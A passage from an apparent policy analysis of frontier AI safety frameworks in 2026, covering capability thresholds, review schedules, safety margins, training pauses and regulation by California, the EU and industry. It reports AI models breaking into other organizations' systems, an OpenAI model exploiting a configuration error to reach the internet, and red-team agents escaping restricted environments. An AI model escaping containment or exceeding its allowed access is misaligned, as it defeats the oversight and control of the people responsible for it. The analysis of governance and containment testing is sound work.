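The real figures were also close to the threshold. METR calculated from the numbers in the unredacted August report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

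The March 2025 definition already covered a "projected" increase, so Anthropic did not add this part later to help explain itself. Counting expected progress also makes sense because benchmark results appear after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will act months late. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from such lagging indicators.

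Forecasts have the disadvantage of being harder to check than results. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also kept METR from publishing the forecasts METR had seen, saying the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

The company did not explain what had changed in the eight days since the first amendment. METR had published its findings during that time. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. METR warned that this might apply only to well-defined tasks that are easy to grade. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic co-founder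 Sam McCandlish, who said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood in relation to its policy. METR's work may have prompted the decision, but the timing alone does not show that.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Under the policy, the company could have waited until its next risk report, due by February 2027, to disclose it. But a company can be liable to investors for leaving something important out of a prospectus. The public probably learned about the threshold when it did because Anthropic was selling shares.

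### What was ready in November 2026

Under the 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration in research would have required at least ASL-4 security, designed to stop states from stealing the weights. Anthropic also expected to need a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. It never specified the ASL-4 standard, and it removed the requirement less than nine months before announcing that it had met the new version of the acceleration threshold.

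We can't be sure Anthropic would also have met the old version, because the baselines differ. If it had, the old policy would have required safeguards that nobody had defined. Anthropic would have had to write them in a hurry, stop work or use its exception for reckless competitors. The 2023 promise to define each level early was meant to prevent this situation.

Under the new policy, meeting the threshold activates the company's own plan, but in November Anthropic had not yet decided parts of its response. It wrote in the second amendment that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. In the first amendment, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, Anthropic had said it did not plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding. It was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. That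 change would add an important rule, but it too was deferred, and the company was still considering it after meeting the threshold.

Anthropic also seems to have thought its security needed more work. It later postponed training its next flagship model from November to January 2027. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, the main reason was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve control of its behaviour.

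Some of the preparation was on time. Version 3.0 introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of safety goals that Anthropic describes as targets rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic said it had met two of them by 2 April 2026.

One goal was to launch ambitious "moonshot" projects on security. The company then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which did not weaken its commitment. A second goal was to write an internal report on how keeping user data for different periods could improve its safeguards. The company met a third goal, for finding weaknesses in its weapons filters, almost three months before the deadline and five weeks before it announced that it had met the research threshold.

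The third of these goals is more informative than the others because it describes a result, although Anthropic judged that result itself. Launching a project is an early step towards better security, and outsiders cannot read an internal report to assess its quality.

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a Roadmap goal easier simply because it cannot reach it. That wording still allows the company to ease a goal for that reason, but Anthropic also promises to keep old versions of the Roadmap online and to discuss missed or altered goals in its risk reports. If it keeps those promises, anyone can compare the versions and see which goals have become easier.

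### OpenAI's "critical" level

OpenAI kept a stricter rule for its highest level of cyber risk. Under its April 2025 framework, a model was "critical" if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. By default, development of such a model would halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards.

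That text specified safeguards only for the level below, "high". OpenAI first applied that level to cyber risk in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, while preparing a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, it said that it could not rule out that Astra was critical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

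In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first critical model for cyber risk. It began releasing the model to selected organizations two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's full abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The extra protection therefore came before the release, but possibly after the model had reached the level. This matters because the rule applied to development as well as release. A model at that level could be stolen, or cause harm inside the company, before any customer used it.

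Whether OpenAI followed its 2025 rule depends on whether Astra was already critical in early August and whether the company's stronger controls were the missing safeguards, both of which OpenAI judged for itself. If Astra was critical, the rule called for a halt to all further development until the company had specified those safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that didn't meet the stronger controls, so if those controls were a temporary measure, it should have stopped everything.

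The default rule may still have helped. It gave OpenAI a written reason to restrict its own work once the company could no longer rule out the critical level, and OpenAI kept that level in place when a valuable model reached it. But OpenAI might have taken the same precautions without the rule, especially since a model that can break into well-defended systems is an obvious danger to the company that owns it.

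### Seoul, Google DeepMind and xAI

Of the sixteen companies that promised at Seoul to publish frameworks by the Paris summit, ten appear in METR's 2025 list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Several published in the last two weeks before the summit, which suggests that the deadline made a difference. The six companies not on the list, including Mistral, the best-known AI developer in France, were criticized but faced no other penalty.

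Each company had promised a document setting out thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless it was adequately reduced. Many left the thresholds vague, as SaferAI's low scores for risk tolerance showed. Frameworks are easy to count at a summit, but someone has to read them to check whether they include the thresholds.

When Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, it also set itself the goal of implementing it by early 2025. On 4 February 2025 it released a second version, which recommended security levels for its main thresholds. The company had never set a date for linking thresholds to safeguards, and these recommendations supplied part of that missing link.

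It was harder to tell whether the framework was working in practice. Google's next flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in March 2025. According to Obsolete, Google did not publish a safety report for weeks, and the first version, in April, contained little detail. Google may have done all the tests on time, but it had published no results to show this when people started using the model.

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the revision in August, about three months late. In July it had released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time. The draft had been written for future models that were not yet in development, so it may not have covered Grok 4 at all. xAI had not said what would apply if the revision was late, and it launched the model without one.

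## When should the review take place?

xAI gave itself a date for revising its draft, and Grok 4 came out before the revision did. A company doesn't have to rely on dates. It can also promise a review whenever its models have improved by a set amount, or when something happens, such as an incident or the completion of a new model. The choice of trigger affects how far the models can get ahead of the rules before anyone has to look at the rules again.

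"Review" can mean checking what the models can do now and whether their safeguards are still good enough. It can also mean checking the framework itself, including its thresholds and any terms the company left blank. A company could test its models every week and still leave a bad threshold in place for years.

California's Senate Bill 53 sets minimum intervals for both jobs. So does the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's policy has required a risk report every three to six months since February 2026, as Williams and Freund describe.

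| Text | What the company must review | How often |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its framework | At least once a year |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models (a summary for the state) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses |
| EU Code | Its framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate |
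| EU Code | Its report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Anthropic's policy | The risks from its models | Every three to six months |

A company that does only what these texts require will therefore review its models two to four times a year and its thresholds once a year. SB 53 also requires companies to state in their frameworks what would trigger an earlier update, but it lets them choose the triggers.

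### What a year of progress does to a threshold

Whether a year between reviews is too long depends on how fast the models improve. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in the *t* months between reviews. The table shows this factor for three doubling times.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
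| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

The four-month figure comes from Anthropic and is cited in a Fudan University commentary on the company's research. It describes the length of task that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic, models could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and later managed 12-hour tasks.

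Those endpoints suggest that four months may be too slow. Going from four minutes to 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings. If models reached 12 hours in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, each doubling took about three months. METR, which devised the measure, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Time horizons would grow about 16-fold in a year at the faster rate and about threefold at the slower one.

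Task length also doesn't measure risk, so a company can use the arithmetic to estimate how quickly its evidence goes out of date, but not how much danger it has missed. A model that can do eight times as much work without help isn't eight times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The measure comes mostly from software tasks with clear answers, and a model could improve at those without getting any better at advising someone on how to grow a virus. It could also gain one missing laboratory skill and become much more dangerous while its task length barely changed. And the risk depends on safeguards, which the measure doesn't account for.

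The pace of AI progress can change between reviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data to estimate how much faster its models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, six months between reviews would bring as much progress as about 11 months did before, or 9 to 17 months across the confidence interval. For a review to cover only six months of progress at the old pace, Anthropic would have to hold it after a little over three months.

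METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. The estimate has also changed quickly. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of "at least" 1.5 times only about six weeks earlier.

### Counting capability instead of months

A company can tie reviews to progress so that it doesn't have to guess how fast progress will be. The earliest frameworks measured progress by effective compute. OpenAI's 2023 beta called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, Anthropic's first policy set the figure at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework set a target of sixfold.

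Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier grew about 35-fold a year. At that average pace, it would double every 2.3 months, quadruple every 4.7 months and grow sixfold every six months. Anthropic also tested every three months, so the scheduled test would usually have come before the fourfold trigger. If compute had quadrupled twice as fast, the fourfold trigger would have come every 2.3 months, without anyone having to rewrite the policy.

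The weakness of this trigger is that the company has to estimate the increase in effective compute. Better tools and instructions can also improve a finished model without a new training run that would prompt the company to update its estimate. A company could use test scores instead, but scores depend on how well it draws out the model's abilities, and a test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. A date needs no measurement, so it is a good backstop for a trigger that may fail to prompt a review.

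### New models and accidents

A new model is the most natural event to prompt a review, but companies have to decide when in the model's life to hold it. Release is a late point for a review. METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 partly because METR counted models that Anthropic had not released. Those models could already be helping with research and worth stealing.

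*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law. The law would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks before training it and again before using it internally, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).

Incidents, by contrast, are useful because they can expose a danger that no threshold covers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases between July and September 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another organization's systems.

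A review triggered by an incident can only start once someone notices the incident. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google reported it on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. If AI capabilities double every four months, that delay is a full doubling. Anthropic found its three cases by going back through 141,000 test runs. A company that doesn't search its records will find fewer incidents, so holding reviews only after incidents rewards companies for not looking. Such reviews also come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

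Each trigger fails in different circumstances, so a company can use all of them and hold the review at whichever comes first. The EU Code partly does this by setting a 12-month limit and requiring an earlier review if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. An incident involving one company's model can also trigger reviews at other companies with similar models.

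The schedule also has to allow for the time a review takes. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR published its outside review of part of that report on 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July date. If the measure doubled every four months, it would have grown by a factor of 1.9 in that time.

### How far below the threshold to start

Because safeguards can take months to build, a company needs a safety margin, a lower alarm level that gives it time to act. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level just after a test, so the company loses the whole interval before the next test as well as the time it needs to get safeguards working. The margin has to cover both:

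*margin = 2^((months between tests + months to get safeguards working) ÷ doubling time in months)*

Suppose a company sets its threshold for automated AI research at tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. Task length is a more natural measure for research than for weapons. The company tests its models every three months and needs seven months to get its safeguards running, about as long as Anthropic took between publishing its plan for ASL-3 in October 2024 and launching with those safeguards in May 2025. If the length of tasks its models can do doubles every four months, it will grow by a factor of 5.7 over those ten months. The company should therefore start work on the safeguards when its models can do tasks of about seven hours (40 ÷ 5.7).

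| Case | Time needed | Growth in that time | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months, safeguards take seven | 10 months | 5.7 times | 7 hours |
| Same, but with monthly tests | 8 months | 4 times | 10 hours |
| Same as the first case, but the company must spend two months writing the safeguards first | 12 months | 8 times | 5 hours |
| Same as the first case, but capability doubles every two months | 10 months | 32 times | 1¼ hours |

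In the third case, a company that has put off writing its safeguards has to set its alarm at five hours instead of seven. If it keeps the alarm at seven, it may be two months late. The fourth case is more worrying. If the company sets its alarm at seven hours and progress then speeds up to a doubling every two months, a model could reach the threshold after five months, when the safeguards are still five months away.

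Anthropic originally required a sixfold gap in effective compute, which was a margin of this kind. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year, it grows sixfold in about six months. Anthropic later took about a month longer than that to get from its plan to working ASL-3 safeguards.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but capability often jumps from one model to the next. If a company tests only finished models and each one manages tasks three times as long as the last, the measured task length can go from just under seven hours to about 20 in one step. Testing during training would reveal some of that increase sooner. A large margin is also expensive, because the company pays for safeguards long before it needs them, if it ever does. It could spread the cost by writing the safeguards at the first alarm and installing them at a second, higher one, provided the gap between the second alarm and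 the threshold still leaves enough time to install them.

### If nobody finishes the review in time

A framework that sets a review date should also say what happens if the company misses it. The weakest option is to let work continue, as xAI did, because the company then faces no consequence for the delay.

Alternatively, the last rule can stay in force until the company replaces it. SB 53 has roughly this effect, since a company must keep following its published framework, and the law doesn't halt its work if the annual review is overdue. This is a sensible default for a threshold that exists but is out of date. It doesn't help with a deferred term, which has no earlier version to keep in force.

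Another option is to stop work when a review is late. This gives everyone at the company a reason to finish on time, but the penalty can be badly out of proportion to the delay. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its deadline, and a strict rule would have halted its training. Managers facing a shutdown are also likely to approve whatever draft exists just before the deadline, so the rule may produce reviews that are on time but not carefully considered.

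A graduated rule would avoid most of this. For the first 30 days, say, the old text would stand. After that, the company could keep using the models it had already reviewed, but it could not train or deploy a more capable one. Work on security and safety would be exempt. The 30 days would not apply if the review was supposed to fill in a missing threshold or safeguard, because there would be no old text to fall back on. Outsiders could check the date, but they would often have to take the company's word for which models it was training.

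### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the autumn of 2026 without having written down how they would resume it.

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, which led the company to suspend training of its most capable models. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents got out through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It restarted training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

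OpenAI explained the restart by saying that it had made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. It gave no number for how long agents had to fail to find such a route, or for how hard a route had to be before it no longer counted as trivial. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows that the public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

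The decision may well have been right. Attacking your own defences is a much better basis for restarting than waiting for a set date, and OpenAI could hardly have written an exit test for an incident it had not foreseen. But it could have set one in the first days of the pause, for example by promising to restart only after 200 agents had attacked the repaired system for a week without reaching the internet. Instead, it decided what was enough to restart while the pause was hurting its competitive position, an effect OpenAI has acknowledged, according to Business Standard.

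No incident prompted Anthropic's hold. On 30 November, 20 days after the company said it had met its threshold for automated research, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and control. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and, according to Mathur, has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

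These figures describe effort, so an outsider can't tell from them how many issues remain or how many would be too many to start training. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The hold therefore has a review date, which OpenAI's did not, but the test is still whether the company itself is satisfied.

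In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the delay was so large, it is decent evidence that a company will sometimes stop voluntarily, but also a reason to doubt that it would do so every time a review ran late.

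Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. The end of training triggers a fixed wait, which Amodei said the company might lengthen. He recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

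Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days far too short. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself, which would make the waits total 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126.

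The exact figures depend on one speculative model, but they are small because researchers carry on with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. The waiting period therefore does little to slow them down. It is more useful as time for a review, since 14 days may be enough to run a set of tests that already exists. If the tests go badly, though, 14 days is far too short to write and install a missing safeguard, so Anthropic would still need a rule for what happens on day 15.

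### More reviews, more chances to weaken a rule

The drawback of frequent reviews is that each one gives someone a chance to argue for loosening the framework. Suppose each review has a 5 per cent chance of weakening a particular rule. Over three years, the chance that the rule is weakened at least once would be 14 per cent with annual reviews (1 − 0.95³) and 46 per cent with quarterly reviews (1 − 0.95¹²).

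Anthropic's record gives the worry some support. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and version 3.4, the fourth revision in 134 days, on 8 July. In two of the revisions, Anthropic settled on the definition of faster research that was harder to meet. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, the dates the reports cover and redactions. But the 29 April revision tightened the policy. According to Anthropic, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

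The biggest retreat, version 3.0, came after more than nine months without a new version. So the 5 per cent in the example is probably not constant. Pressure can build up while a framework goes unrevised, and a company that reviews rarely may make one large cut instead of several small ones. One company's history is limited evidence, but it doesn't suggest that fewer reviews would have protected the old promises.

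A better remedy is to separate reviews from amendments. A company could check its models and thresholds every three months, tighten the framework whenever the evidence justified it, and consider loosening it only once a year.

The company could also announce any loosening of its framework in advance. SB 53 requires a company to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, which can mean after the change has taken effect. Four months' notice would be a much stronger protection. If capability doubles every four months, the company would have to propose the weaker rule when its models were about half as capable as they would be when the rule took effect. This would make it harder to tailor the rule to a launch that was already scheduled.

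The strictest version would let the company tighten its thresholds but never loosen them. Managers who know that they can never undo a strict threshold will hesitate to set one. The rule would also lock in mistakes, such as a test that flags harmless models. Requiring long notice before loosening a threshold is a better compromise, with a narrow exception for a rule that turns out to be dangerous, such as one that prevents an urgent security repair.

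Any such scheme needs a way to tell loosening from clarification, and companies will usually prefer to call a change a clarification. A practical test is to apply the old and new wording to the company's current models and to those it expects to finish in the next year. If any of these models would need fewer safeguards under the new wording than under at least one reasonable reading of the old, the change is a loosening and the notice period applies. Anthropic's April revision would probably have counted as a loosening, since it ruled out a reading under which doubling researchers' productivity was enough to meet the threshold.

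## Who should settle the thresholds?

Advance notice would make it harder for a company to loosen its thresholds, but the company would still choose them. Choosing them requires technical knowledge, most of which is held by developers. The choice also determines how much danger other people will live with, and those people have no say in the company's decisions. The thresholds could be set by the developer itself, an association of developers, or a government.

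### California holds companies to their own words

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers set their own thresholds. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches a list of subjects, including thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

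Under the law, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. But the law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident and doesn't give a probability, so a company could write a valid framework whether the highest chance it accepts is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing such laws, explains that California wanted to avoid regulating too early or too late. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can check the companies' claims, and the state gathers evidence for later rules.

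In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) had already defended rough early commitments as a "minimum viable product" that a company tries out, finds flaws in and improves. He suggested that critics focus less on missing rigor and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list their open questions and eventually resolve them.

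Enforcing a company's own commitments gives it a reason to word them vaguely. Suppose one developer promises that its model will refuse 95 per cent of dangerous biology questions, and another promises "appropriate" refusals. If both models refuse 93 per cent, only the first developer has broken its framework.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests the worry is realistic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He concludes that a company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". A more innocent explanation is that the law has its own list of subjects and a company may want a voluntary policy that goes further. Either way, a developer can put its more ambitious promises in a document where breaking them does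 some damage to its reputation but brings no penalty for violating its legal framework.

SB 53 limits the problem because a developer can't skip the subject of thresholds, and anyone can compare its answer with its rivals'. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer only has to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, so describing a committee and the factors it weighs might be enough to comply.

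A lot depends on how much detail California expects. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. A reasonable minimum would be for each threshold to specify the test, the score, the safeguards it triggers and the person who decides. A company that had not settled an item would have to say so, give a date for settling it and state a default rule to apply until then. It could still revise its framework as Karnofsky recommends, but everyone could see which items were missing.

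Penalties would also have to make a vague promise cost more than a precise one. If the developer that promised 95 per cent has a 1 in 5 chance of missing its target and paying $1 million, its precise promise costs it $200,000 on average, while a vague one would cost nothing. A $1 million penalty for leaving out the number would make precision cheaper, but the developer could then protect itself by promising to refuse only 50 per cent. The main reason to let somebody else choose the threshold is that a duty to be precise does not make developers choose a strict one.

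### A standards body run by its members

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning to create their own standards body for AI safety, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which cites people familiar with the matter. They hope to launch it, apparently as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Outsiders can't judge how strict it will be until it exists. Without government oversight, its members would control it unless they gave outsiders votes.

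A shared body could set a common threshold that burdens all the competitors at once, which no single developer can do. It could also strengthen Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safeguards. That promise depends on evidence about those rivals, and a common inspector could supply it, because companies might show the inspector security measures that they keep secret from each other.

The members also share an interest in rules that none of them finds burdensome. Suppose the strictest limits that three companies would accept are 10, 20 and 40 on some scale of danger. If all three must agree, the limit will be 40. A majority vote would lower it to 20, but the most permissive company could leave, and companies that never joined, such as Meta and xAI, which are not among the three reported founders, could ignore the result. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because an agreement between competitors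 to hold back products can look like a cartel even when the motive is safety.

The American nuclear industry has shown that a body of this kind can be demanding. Its power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they realized that one careless operator could ruin all of them. The institute inspects and grades plants, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

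But the institute has always worked beside a federal regulator that can close a plant. The institute had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with too little improvement. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressured the owner's board, and the company's top managers left. Its private criticism worked much better once the regulator had acted, but the three AI companies' reported plan leaves the government out.

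### Europe requires thresholds but does not choose them

A government can bind companies that would never join a voluntary industry group, and voters can replace the government. The European Union has used this power more than California has, but both have left developers to set the thresholds.

The EU's AI Act imposes general duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That number determines which companies have these duties but doesn't set how much risk they may take.

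The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a company must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable.

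The Code requires at least one tier that the company's model has not yet reached. This closely resembles the ASL-4 promise that Anthropic dropped in March 2025, but the Code applies its rule to each risk separately, so it does not need a single scale for all risks.

The company still sets the thresholds, and it could define a tier that is measurable but far too lenient. But it must show the EU's AI Office its unredacted framework, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Like California's attorney general, the Commission can examine whether a company followed its framework. It can also examine whether the framework was good enough, which gives the company much less reason to be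 vague.

The Commission's power to reject a company's tier has limits. Meta refused to sign the Code, though it still has to comply with the act. The Commission's staff also have to understand a company's evidence well enough to explain what is wrong with it before they can reject the tier.

### Can a government keep up?

Governments also leave terms undefined, sometimes for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the term "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

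The institute was commenting on a proposed framework that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal agency, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

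American drug law once had a similar default. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the reviewer Frances Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete to restart the 60-day period. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress changed the default so that a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. A slow regulator is much less dangerous under the newer rule, but it can keep useful products from people who need them.

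More money would help with the delay. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. That is about a thousandth of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its November public share sale, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Expertise is also less concentrated in companies than people usually assume, because experts take jobs in government too. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

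Those moves also illustrate a different danger, that the companies will end up writing the government's rules. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's latest proposals for legislation regulatory capture. An established company can benefit from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier developers, which weakens that version of the charge. A subtler version is harder to answer, because an agency that relies on the leading companies for its evidence may settle on thresholds that their next models fall below.

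Aviation offers one way to divide the work between regulators and companies. American regulators require that a failure that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as roughly one chance in a billion per hour of flight. Manufacturers then propose how to show that a design meets the target. The regulator can know less about the aircraft than its designers do, but it has to check their reasoning. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the regulator had delegated much of that checking to Boeing's own employees. The strict public target did not help, because Boeing had itself assessed the danger of a failure in one control system and underestimated it.

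### The proposals of autumn 2026

During 2026, several companies and organizations proposed ways to move some of these decisions outside the individual developer. Their proposals are themselves phased.

| Proposal | What it fixes | What it defers | Who would decide | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 29 September | Four layers of controls and audits | Standards for those controls, including any thresholds | The companies, at regular meetings | No date |
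| Amodei's principles for a law, 30 November | Five duties, including a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor | Capability thresholds | A qualified government agency | After a law passes |
| OpenAI's capability limits, 30 November | Two principles, a preferred measure and the subject of the first safety test | All values, and how to enforce them | Developers for shared standards; "society" for the ultimate limit | No date |
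| Institute for Progress plan, August | A two-step response to automated AI research | The level at which it becomes dangerous | Government, with CAISI writing guidelines | Preparation to start now |

President Trump signed the Accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and OpenAI. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance, and does not settle what auditors must test. The companies agreed to develop standards together, and SAFA could take on that work.

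A deeper gap in the Accord is that the company decides what its controls are intended to achieve. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a company intends its filters to stop 40 per cent of attacks and they stop 41 per cent, the auditor can truthfully report that they are operating as intended.

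Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that it leaves other questions unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord's flexibility is useful for controls that engineers are still inventing, but it is a poor reason to omit a date by which the companies will publish their first standard.

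Trump did set one deadline that day, in a separate executive order. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, he told officials to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. Because the new term replaces the old one, agencies could use the definition to decide what counts as AI, but not which AI is too dangerous.

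Amodei would give the state far more power. In June, Anthropic (2026) had already proposed that frontier developers answer to an agency with authority to act on the results of safety tests. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the plan would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government would review these criteria at least annually and eventually replace the computing threshold with a measure of capability.

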